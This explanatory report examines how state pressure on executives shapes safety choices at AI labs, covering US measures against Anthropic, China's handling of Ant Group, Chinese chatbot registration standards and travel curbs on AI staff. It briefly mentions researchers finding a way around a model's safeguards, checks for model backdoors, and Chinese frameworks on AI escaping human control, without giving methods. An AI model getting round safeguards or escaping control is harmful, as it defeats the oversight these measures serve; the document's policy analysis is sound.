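# How state pressure on tech executives shapes safety choices at frontier AI labs

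## What state pressure on executives is and how to judge its effect on safety

State pressure on technology executives is the use of government power to change what a company does through the people who run it. It can take the form of laws, licences, contracts, summonses, travel bans, threats or private requests. American officials used such methods on steelmakers and radio stations decades ago. Governments now use them on frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek that develop the most capable general AI models. These labs still decide for themselves much of what they do to keep their models from causing harm, so it matters whether state pressure makes them more or less careful.

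The US government's treatment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers evidence for both answers. On 4 March 2026 the company received a letter from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) designating it a supply-chain risk. This punished Anthropic for refusing to give up two limits on military use of Claude, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, which its chief executive Dario Amodei explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). On 12 June the government pushed Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards by putting export controls on its two newest models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic switched both models off for all users and worked with officials on a stronger filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to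 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Formal and informal leverage

State leverage is a government's ability to change a company's conduct by imposing, threatening or withholding something its leaders care about. Officials can use a legal act, such as an order, fine, licence, designation or prosecution (formal leverage), or apply pressure without one, through requests, summonses, public attacks or hints of later punishment (informal leverage).

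Both measures against Anthropic were formal. A supply-chain-risk designation is a US finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it excludes the supplier from defence work. The June order was probably an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a named item now needs an export licence. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and it does not publish them. The June order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls that breadth unprecedented.

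Americans call informal state pressure "jawboning", in which officials press private companies, without a legal order, to change what they say, carry or do. The law professor Genevieve Lakier traces its long history in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026). In the 1950s, police and prosecutors sent booksellers lists of titles they thought unfit for sale, sometimes with a warning of prosecution, and almost all the booksellers complied. The officials rarely expected to prosecute anyone, and many admitted that courts would not uphold their judgements.

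China has a more official version, the regulatory interview (*yuetan*), in which an agency summons a company's executives and tells them what it expects. The interview has no direct legal effect but often comes before enforcement, Ng explains in the competition-policy site ProMarket. Since 2023, antitrust regulators have followed a fixed sequence of steps. A company that ignores a reminder letter gets an interview notice and must submit written corrective measures by a deadline. If it still does not comply, it may face a formal investigation and then a penalty.

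So an interview is informal leverage backed by formal leverage, and much of its force depends on whether executives believe formal action will follow. Executives at the travel platform Ctrip apparently did not expect it to. Local regulators in Guizhou and Zhengzhou interviewed the company in 2025, and it corrected nothing of substance. The national regulator then opened its own investigation, found the same practices, and penalised the company in July 2026.

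Some companies practise anticipatory compliance, which means changing their conduct to avoid a punishment that nobody has yet explicitly threatened. In 1971 the US broadcasting regulator hinted that stations playing songs in praise of drugs might lose their licences, and later sent round a list of 22 songs. Stations across the country dropped the songs. Lakier notes that some also stopped playing certain artists altogether.

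### The levers

Eight levers turn up again and again, sometimes several at once.

- Approvals and licences: by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their cybersecurity models, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.
- Contracts: in February 2026 President Trump announced that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026).
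- Fines: China's market regulator took 5.18 billion yuan (about $720 million) from Ctrip in fines and confiscated gains.
- Prosecution or detention: French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024.
- Exit bans, meaning orders or instructions that stop a person from leaving a country: the French judge who released Durov four days later barred him from leaving France.
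- Summonses: China's market regulator called in seven internet platforms in February 2026 and warned them against cut-throat competition, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026).
- Public attacks: Trump told the news site Politico that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs".
- Private requests: in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British government testers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

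Official descriptions of state pressure can mislead. The White House calls the labs' part in the partner-list arrangement "voluntary", but people familiar with it told the broadcaster CNBC that it was not. Different forms of pressure also arrive close together. Trump's instruction to the agencies and the designation letter reached Anthropic within a week of each other, so it is hard to attribute an effect to either one alone.

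How well a form of state pressure works depends a good deal on what compliance costs the company. A radio station loses almost nothing by dropping 22 songs, but it could lose its whole business if it lost its licence. In 1962, President Kennedy threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts if they raised prices. They gave way, but in less than a year all of them had put prices up again. Lakier attributes the difference to the cost of complying, since steel companies competed mostly on price.

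If the same logic holds for AI, a government should find it easy to get a lab to adjust a filter but much harder to get it to delay a profitable model for long. Larger companies may also be more able to refuse. Social media companies turned down many of the Biden administration's requests to remove posts about Covid-19, while the booksellers of the 1950s hardly ever refused.

### Why pressure on a person differs from pressure on a firm

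Ctrip paid its penalty with company money. Its executives may have lost money through their shares or bonuses, but they remained free. An executive who faces arrest or a ban on leaving the country cannot pass that punishment on to shareholders. This is the clearest difference between pressuring a firm and pressuring the person who runs it, and it is why a threat to someone's liberty can work where a large fine does not.

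Attacks on reputation also affect executives personally, because a chief executive has to answer in public under their own name, without the distance that lawyers and a press office give a company. In March 2026 Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post he had written within hours of Trump's announcement about Anthropic, but he did not give up either of the two limits. The episode is small, but it shows that a leader's manner and a company's policy can change independently.

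A regulator whose approval a company needs can also put the founder's control of it at risk. Founders often care more about running their company than about its profits in a given year. Jack Ma gave up control of the Chinese payments company Ant Group in 2023, a little over two years after regulators halted its stock market listing.

The difference matters for safety because the person who would suffer the consequences of refusing is also the person who decides. A founder under personal threat may agree to things that the firm, weighing only its own interests, would have fought in court. That could mean adopting a safeguard the founder had resisted as too expensive, or just as well dropping one that the staff wanted to keep. This is reasoning from incentives and does not settle any particular case, since some executives refuse out of conviction and some give way under very little pressure.

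### What "safety" covers

A safety measure is a step a lab takes to reduce harm from its models. Examples include staged release, in which a few trusted customers get a model before everyone else, and outside audits. Four kinds of safety measure matter most in disputes with governments.

Controls on dangerous abilities stop a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Labs train models to decline such requests and run classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and block it when it looks harmful. These controls can also block harmless requests. The filter that Anthropic built in June 2026 blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

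Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the lab offers it to users. Labs do this themselves, and two government bodies do it with them by voluntary agreement. These are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Cabinet Office, and a centre in the US Commerce Department that was called CAISI until official terminology changed in September 2026 and is now CAISSI. The US centre concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* by NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation among the centre's tasks, so the centre is not a neutral tester. Its officials have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press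 story that PBS News published as *AP sources* (2026). The closer the testers are to the White House, the more easily officials can use a test to put pressure on a lab.

Model security means protecting a model, especially its weights, which are the learned numbers someone would need to run a copy. A lab can do this well and still be poor at the rest of safety, because a well-guarded model may still do harm when paying customers use it.

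Use restrictions are a lab's rules, in a contract or a policy, against using its model for a given purpose. Unlike the other measures, they can bind the government. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's two limits, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the military must be free to use technology for "all lawful purposes". A state has obvious reasons to want a lab to block hackers, but much less reason to want it to block the state's own officers. On that view, Washington's actions in March and June were not contradictory.

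Officials also use the word "safety" to mean removing content that a government finds politically or socially unwanted, and this is often what states mean when they ask a company to make its product safe. China is the clearest example. In a note to China's standard for generative AI services, translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out that the word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* interprets the standard as mainly about political censorship. An earlier technical document directed developers, without any detail, to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the draft of the national standard left that passage out. In a separate draft on training data, which CSET also translated, the list of "main safety and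 security risks" opens with content that violates socialist core values.

Western governments have made similar demands, usually under other names. In July 2021 the Biden White House cited public health when it called on Facebook to act faster against false posts about Covid-19 vaccines, and President Biden said the platform was "killing people". Since then London and Washington have tried to separate the two meanings of "safety". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Later that year the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and complained of "censorship and regulations". FedScoop reported that the institute's main job stayed more or less the same. A change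 in wording is therefore weak evidence that labs have changed what they do. A company's promise to be "safe" is also weak evidence if the official who asked for it had censorship in mind.

### Five questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare a Chinese summons with an American export order.

1. What did the state demand? It may have wanted a new safeguard, the end of an old one, or something unrelated to safety.
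2. With which lever? A published order leaves a record, and a telephone call may leave none.
3. What did the company change? Its conduct counts for more than its announcements.
4. Would it have changed anyway?
5. Did the change last?

The fourth is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done in the same month without the pressure, and companies usually have their own reasons to act. Democratic senators called on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube throughout 2020 to remove Donald Trump's posts or suspend his accounts, and for months the platforms ignored them. They suspended Trump only after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Lakier (2021) concluded in an earlier essay, *Informal Government Coercion and The Problem of "Jawboning"*, that the damage to the platforms' reputations and the trouble inside the companies had become too much to bear. So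 the senators' pressure probably did not cause the suspensions.

The case of Anthropic's June filter shows that state pressure can explain some of a company's safety measures but not others. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before the models' launch, before any order, so the order cannot explain that increase. The order very likely does explain the filter, which Anthropic trained within about two weeks to block the one technique in the Amazon report, even though it had found in its own tests that weaker models on the market could do the same things. The order may partly explain the company's new pledges on pre-release testing, which build on nearly two years of earlier work with the government.

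That account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in looking both cooperative and careful. Companies seldom like to admit that they gave in to pressure. When credit card firms cut off the classified-advertising site Backpage after letters from an Illinois sheriff, their spokesmen denied that government pressure was the reason, but a federal appeals court concluded that it was. Officials, by contrast, may take credit for something a company had already planned. Informal leverage may leave no documents to check either story against. The effect of anticipatory compliance is even harder to judge, because the company changes its behavior before any demand is made, so there is no clear date for a before-and-after comparison.

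Plans that a lab wrote down before the demand can help show the effect of the pressure, as can comparisons with rival labs that did not face the demand. What the lab does after the pressure eases may be the most informative evidence. The steel companies' price rises, for example, are good evidence that Kennedy's threats, and not the companies' own judgement, had held prices down. A lasting change is harder to interpret, since the lab may have come to see its value or may believe that the threat still stands.

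## Ant Group and Jack Ma, 2020 to 2023

Ant Group is a Chinese payments and lending company that grew out of the online retailer Alibaba. In November 2020 the authorities stopped its stock market listing, the largest ever planned, two days before trading was due to start. They then made the company restructure its lending business, and its founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public life. The case predates today's frontier labs, but it showed technology founders in China what the state could do to them.

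### How Ant lent other people's money

Ant's app, Alipay, had more than a billion users by 2020. It brought in customers for Huabei, which works like a credit card, and Jiebei, which makes small cash loans. In June 2020 consumers owed about 1.7 trillion yuan on loans made through Ant's platform, and small businesses owed about 0.4 trillion. About 98% of the money came from banks and other partners or from investors who had bought the loans as securities, according to Ant Group's prospectus. Ant found the borrowers, assessed their credit and took a fee that grew with the amount lent.

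An invented example, which leaves out interest and running costs, shows why the missing 98% mattered. Suppose a platform arranges 100 billion yuan of loans, and the banks pay it 2 yuan for every 100 yuan they lend.

| | Platform funds 2% | Platform funds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Its own money in the loans | 2 billion | 30 billion |
| Fees from the banks | 1.96 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Its loss if borrowers never repay 2% | 0.04 billion | 0.6 billion |
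| Its loss if borrowers never repay 8% | 0.16 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Fees minus losses in the 8% case | 1.8 billion gain | 1 billion loss |

When bad loans quadruple, the platform that funds 2% of each loan loses little. It still gains by lending more, even to weaker borrowers, because the banks take nearly all the losses. The platform that funds 30% would lose money, though interest on its share would offset some of the loss, so it has a strong reason to turn weak borrowers away. It also grows more slowly, since another 100 billion yuan of loans would take 30 billion of its own money instead of 2 billion.

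Ant answered that its partner banks assessed the loans independently, and that a platform that sent them bad borrowers would eventually lose their business. But regulators had recent reasons to doubt this. Peer-to-peer lending sites, which matched savers with borrowers online, had collapsed at an estimated cost of $115 billion, according to Rui Ma and Ying Lu, who write the newsletter Tech Buzz China. They also write that Ant had once turned about $400 million of capital into more than $50 billion of loans by selling loans to investors and lending out the proceeds some 40 times over. Ant had stopped doing this by 2018. The law firm Akin Gump's *China Fintech* (2020) explains that local finance offices, not the national banking regulator, still supervised online lenders of this kind, and that some of these lenders put up only 1% of a loan.

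### From the speech to the suspension

On 24 October 2020, the day after Ant set its share price, Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai. China's vice-president had given the opening remarks, and many current and former central bankers attended. Ma compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, to a club for old people, and said that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent only against collateral. He said regulators were good at forbidding things and poor at watching how a new business developed. He also said he had been torn about whether to speak, according to the English translation on the blog Interconnected.

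Two days later, the financial magazine Caixin replied with an analysis headlined *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020). Within a week, the state-owned financial press published three pseudonymous articles in favour of regulation, which many readers attributed to serving or former central bankers.

On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators called in Ma, Ant's chairman Eric Jing and its chief executive Simon Hu for a regulatory interview. The same day, the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules for online lenders. A lender would have to fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. The rules would in principle cap an individual's borrowing at 300,000 yuan or a third of their average annual income, whichever was lower, according to China Banking News.

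The 30% rule hurt Ant the most. A 30% share of Ant's whole loan book of 2.1 trillion yuan would be about 630 billion yuan, compared with 42 billion at 2%. The rule covered only joint loans, and Ant could have borrowed part of the money, but Chinese analysts still estimated that it needed at least $20 billion more capital.

On 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, which was worth about $35 billion and due on 5 November. Ant also halted the Hong Kong half of the offering. The exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites as grounds the informal interview held the day before and a change in the regulatory environment that Ant had reported.

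Ant accepted the suspension. Quartz reported that it apologised to investors and promised to "embrace regulation". Quartz also noted that Chinese companies such as TikTok's owner could challenge the Trump administration in American courts, while a company in Ant's position had few ways to contest a decision in China. Ant and its banks called off the share sale and began refunds on 5 November. The exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* described this as the company's own decision, which the exchange "respects and supports".

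### What regulators demanded

The regulators interviewed Ant again on 26 December and published five demands, which the People's Bank of China also issued in English. Ant had to:

- go back to its origins in payments and compete fairly;
- get a licence for its credit-scoring business and protect personal data;
- set up a financial holding company with enough capital;
- correct its lending, insurance and wealth-management businesses;
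- follow the rules on securities, including the sale of packaged loans.

In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power, mainly by pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Days later the financial regulators interviewed Ant for a third time and made more specific demands than before. Ant had to stop steering Alipay users into loans at the moment of payment, and it had to shrink Yu'e Bao, its huge money-market fund. Caixin's *What Regulators Want From Ant Group* (2021) reports that the whole group also had to apply to become a financial holding company. That status puts all of a company's financial businesses under the central bank's supervision.

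Ma gave up control in January 2023, when a change in Ant's voting arrangements cut his share of the votes from more than half to about 6%. In their published demands, officials called for better corporate governance but never mentioned Ma's stake, so it is unclear whether they asked for the change or Ant offered it.

In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income. They also announced that most of the problems in platform companies' financial businesses had been fixed and that they were moving to "normalised supervision", as Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported. The fine was smaller than Ant's profit in a single recent quarter. Ant lost far more in value, falling from about 2.1 trillion yuan on the eve of the listing to 567.1 billion in its own 2023 share buyback.

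### Punishment or prudence

Many foreign commentators concluded that China's leaders had punished Ma for the speech. The timing is the best evidence. Officials had let the listing go forward although the prospectus disclosed that Ant funded only 2% of the lending itself, and that share was as dangerous in September as it was when they stopped the listing. Reuters reported that senior financial officials were furious about the speech and that people close to Ma had tried to get it toned down, according to Fortune (2020). The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing unnamed Chinese officials, that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the listing. Neither Ant nor the government had responded to that story when Reuters covered it (Malay Mail, 2020). The Journal could not establish who first proposed the halt, according to Na, in *Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma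 Yun*.

There is also good evidence that tighter rules were already on the way. The banking regulator introduced rules on banks' online loans in July 2020. On 11 September the State Council, China's cabinet, decided that companies with large financial businesses must apply to become financial holding companies. Ant's prospectus discussed both measures as risks. It also disclosed a plan to put only one subsidiary under the new holding-company rules, and warned that the plan might have to change. Some investors privately doubted in mid-October that the listing would go ahead. Akin Gump's lawyers wrote that the November draft did not particularly surprise the market.

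Rui Ma and Ying Lu think Jack Ma probably knew the draft regulation was coming and gave the speech to head it off, whereas the usual account is that the speech prompted the regulation. Their reading fits the text of the speech, which attacks capital rules more than anything else, but it is an inference. Nobody has published a document showing what Jack Ma had been told.

The content of the later demands also looks like ordinary financial regulation. The newsletter Pekingnology called them "too technical to be persecution" in the title of its *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group*. This argument has some merit, but a government that wanted to punish a finance company would probably also use technical demands. A stronger argument is that regulators applied the main rule to all online platforms. From January 2022, platforms had to provide at least 30% of the money for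 loans they made with commercial banks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The exchange's official reason also has some merit. Retail investors had bid 19.05 trillion yuan for the Shanghai shares, which were priced as those of a fast-growing technology company. If trading had begun on 5 November, they would have owned shares in Ant just after regulators had proposed restricting its main business. But the regulators had partly created this problem by publishing the draft three days before the listing rather than in the summer.

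The speech probably explains why the state acted when it did and so publicly, while the rules explain most of what it then demanded. The public record does not show whether the draft was finished before 24 October, whether it included the 30% figure by then, or whether officials would have let Ant list and tightened the rules afterwards if Ma had not given the speech. After the speech, regulators demanded that the whole group become a holding company, which went further than Ant had planned. That could have been retaliation, or regulators could simply have rejected a plan they had never accepted.

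### What Ant changed

Some of the changes were substantial. Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021), which compares Ant's statement with the regulators', shows that Ant agreed to run Huabei and Jiebei through a licensed consumer finance company, set up a licensed credit-scoring company, and check more carefully whether customers could afford what it sold them. In 2021 Ant also closed Xianghubao, a scheme in which members shared one another's medical bills. It had completed the overhaul by July 2023, which reduced both its profit and its growth, according to Fortune (2023).

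The 30% rule most clearly improved financial safety, because it gave platforms a reason to care whether borrowers could repay. Two other limits kept banks from depending too heavily on online partners. A bank's online loans with any one partner could not exceed 25% of its core capital, and its online loans with all partners combined could not exceed half of its total lending.

Ant would probably have made some of these changes anyway. It had obtained its consumer finance licence in August 2020, two months before the speech, and the 30% rule would have applied to it as it did to other firms. It is much less likely that Ant would have chosen to put the whole group under the central bank's supervision, since it had planned to submit only one subsidiary.

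In March 2021, four months after the suspension, the Financial Times reported that Ant was still resisting pressure to share more of its customer data.

The controls have outlasted the campaign because the most important ones are now general rules. Ant Group has still not listed, and its access to investors has returned only slowly and piecemeal. Caijing's *蚂蚁分拆融资启幕* (2026) reports that its overseas arm, Ant International, raised about $1.2 billion in July 2026 and that three other Ant companies were looking for outside money.

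### The wider crackdown and its cost

The action against Ant began a campaign that reached most of China's large internet companies. On 13 April 2021, the day after Ant's third interview with regulators was made public, the market, internet and tax regulators met 34 technology companies together. In July the internet regulator opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after Didi's shares began trading in New York, and ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The state also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to about three hours of online games a week.

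Investors took these measures together as a sign of how suddenly the rules could change, though the measures had little in common beyond their targets. The lending rules dealt with a known financial risk, the investigation of Didi concerned data and a foreign listing, and the gaming limits were social policy.

In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues measured part of the effect by studying China's antitrust guidelines for internet platforms, which came into force in February 2021 and which officials hoped would make room for smaller competitors. Using data from 2020 to 2022, they compared 41 technology-related industries where the big platforms had been heavily involved to 127 where they had not. They used the difference between the two groups before the guidelines as a baseline, so a shock that hit all industries equally, such as a national slowdown,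 would cancel out.

The number of investments per month in the exposed industries fell by 22.66% relative to the other industries, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. Most of the fall in investment was in early-stage funding. Investors did not seem to be moving their money abroad, and new start-ups were less likely to copy the big platforms' business models. Rong and colleagues think the main cause was uncertainty about which ways of growing would still be allowed.

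The guidelines came three months after Ant's listing was halted, together with fines and investigations, so these figures don't measure the effect of the halt itself. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a written rule from the effect of how officials enforced it. It misses any fear that spread equally through all industries, so the total effect could have been larger. Still, the study gives some support to the idea that pressure on a few famous companies changes the behaviour of many others that the state never approached.

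### What founders learned

Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months after the interview. He reappeared in January 2021 in a short video address to rural teachers, and later spent long periods abroad. Two other founders also stepped back. Colin Huang left the chair of the shopping company Pinduoduo in March 2021, and Zhang Yiming announced that May that he would step down as chief executive of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Both gave personal reasons, and founders do leave for such reasons, so their resignations are only weak evidence of fear.

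The donations are easier to connect with politics. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, set aside 50 billion yuan for social projects in April 2021. It added 50 billion more in August, a day after Xi called on the rich to give more to society. Alibaba promised 100 billion in September. No published order required these donations, so they are a good example of anticipatory compliance.

Founders also became careful about what they said. In May 2021, less than two weeks after the antitrust regulator began investigating the delivery company Meituan, its founder Wang Xing posted a Tang-dynasty poem about an emperor who burned books. Investors took it as criticism of the government, and Meituan's shares fell sharply. Wang deleted the poem and said it was about business competitors.

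The episode gave the state real controls on a real risk and taught executives not to criticise regulators in public. The state did not need to silence executives to get those controls, since the 30% rule would have bound Ant whether or not Ma complained about it. Silence also hurts regulators, because rules improve when people who know the industry can say what is wrong with them. Some of Ma's criticism was reasonable, such as his point that Chinese banks neglected small businesses.

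Ma's return to favour was as public as his fall. On 17 February 2025 Xi held a symposium with leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing, and state television showed Ma sitting in the front rows and shaking Xi's hand. Ma was not among the six entrepreneurs whom state media named as speakers. DIGITIMES's *Jack Ma's rice-field message and Alibaba's new AI confidence* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Ma was planting rice near Hangzhou, in front of photographers, with the heads of Alibaba and Ant and Alibaba's chief scientist.

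Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI lab DeepSeek, was also in the audience. A lab leader in Liang's position has good reason to adopt whatever safety rules Beijing asks for, and equally good reason to keep quiet if the rules are bad or come with limits on researchers' travel. A Chinese lab's acceptance of a rule without complaint is therefore weak evidence that the people who build its models think the rule makes the models safer.

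## China's AI labs: permits, travel approval and exit bans

A Chinese company must register a chatbot with the government before offering it to the public. Since 2025, officials have restricted foreign travel by some of the people who build AI models. In March 2026, they reportedly barred two founders from leaving the country during an investigation into the sale of their company to Meta. The registration rules are public and include numerical tests, but nearly all the reporting on the travel limits relies on unnamed sources.

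### What a chatbot must pass

China's main rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, regulate services rather than models, as the trade publication Compliance Week explains. A lab can train and test any model in-house. Before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, it must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

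Experts disagree about how much power this gives officials. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives two accounts. Lawyers say that many firms now only have to register their assessments with the regulator's local offices, while Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, says that regulators withheld acceptance until a model's safety and security satisfied them, so registration worked more like a licence. Officials who can delay an application indefinitely have most of the power they would have if they could refuse it. Both accounts could be true of different years or different firms.

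The tests come from a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates. Before collecting training data from a source, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. Once the model is trained, at least 90% of a sample of its answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and it must answer all others, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses every delicate topic. The company must also check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

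The standard is based on a February 2024 technical document that sorted 31 risks into five groups. The final version also lists 31 risks, 29 of them in the first four groups, so the grouping appears to be the same.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of socialist core values | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, religion, sex, age |
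| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright, trade secrets |
| Harm to other people's rights | 7 | privacy, reputation, health |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | wrong medical information |

About a quarter of the risks are in the group that includes political content. None of the risks is a dangerous ability such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, though a question about bombs could fall under terrorism. The 2024 document gave the first two groups more weight in the test, with at least 50 questions for each of their risks and at least 20 for each of the others.

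A 90% pass mark makes some sense for offensive remarks, but it would be useless against biological weapons, where one correct answer could be enough to do harm. A lab can pass the test without finding out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, MiniMax and Ant also helped to draft the standard, so their compliance is weaker evidence of state pressure than it would be if officials had written it alone. CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how often they release new models.

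### Rules for dangerous abilities

Chinese officials worry about more than speech. A 2024 safety framework already dealt with AI systems that might escape human control, and a second version in 2025 went further, according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The second version lists more than 30 measures. One is a way to roll a model back to an earlier version during development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that a third version, published in September 2026, also covers AI agents and open-source models.

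These frameworks are mostly guidance, and binding rules have been slower to arrive. In July 2026 the authorities were still building a safety benchmark to address concerns that included data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). In November officials described plans for safety standards covering development through deployment, but AiSeek found no timetable (*China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment*, 2026).

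Trivium China (2026) wrote in July that China also had no standard way to block a model before its release or to decide who could use it. This can be reconciled with Sheehan's account because registration covers services offered to the public in China, and a lab that publishes its model's weights for download does not necessarily offer such a service. Officials, reportedly led by the commerce ministry, were discussing the gap with Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI lab Z.ai.

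In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models and agents, a few months after Washington had used export controls against Anthropic. The controls would cover transferring the technology itself or running it on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Within days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account tied to the state broadcaster and quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Such controls could let officials stop a lab from publishing a dangerous model, but Beijing has so far described them mainly as a way to keep control of its technology.

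### Warnings and surrendered passports

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model surprised the industry, Xi Jinping urged AI leaders to keep a "sense of national duty". The Wall Street Journal then reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang were warning leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* points out that there was no formal ban.

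DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports that March, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The employers kept the passports because, they said, the work might involve state or commercial secrets. Some engineers heard that this was company policy, and others that it was government guidance. The difference hardly matters to the engineers, but without an official order, there is nothing anyone could challenge in court.

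### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion, and the Chinese authorities soon began an investigation.

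In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both men lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Like Jack Ma in 2020, the founders were first summoned, but they were also barred from returning home.

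In April Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus on national security grounds and demanded that Meta undo it. Meta had said that the purchase complied fully with the law. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it had to delete some of the data they had created since the sale "to comply with regulatory requirements", in a note quoted by *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). By early September the company was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

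Meta had no evident reason of its own to give up a company it had owned for four months, so the order almost certainly caused the reversal. The exit ban probably made the order easier to enforce, because the two founders were within Beijing's reach, while the American buyer and the Singapore company largely were not. Beijing also had leverage over Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

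Beijing wanted the company and its founders out of American control. Its actions did not concern the product's safety, and no published demand required Manus to test its agent or limit what the agent could do.

### Approval to travel

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that some AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before going abroad. Citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, the article said agencies had told founders, researchers and executives about the rule, choosing them more for their importance to the country than for their rank. Some engineers had previously only had to report their trips. State companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but extending travel controls to private firms was new.

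The Next Web reported that staff at more companies were surrendering their passports. But the Bloomberg report it relied on describes travel approvals, and mentions held passports only at state companies. The evidence for passport collection beyond DeepSeek is therefore weaker than the evidence for the approval rule.

In September, sources told Bloomberg that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's account of the Bloomberg report, this was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family. The Ukrainian site InternetUA cited two sources as saying that agencies had already told several specialists about the rule for relatives.

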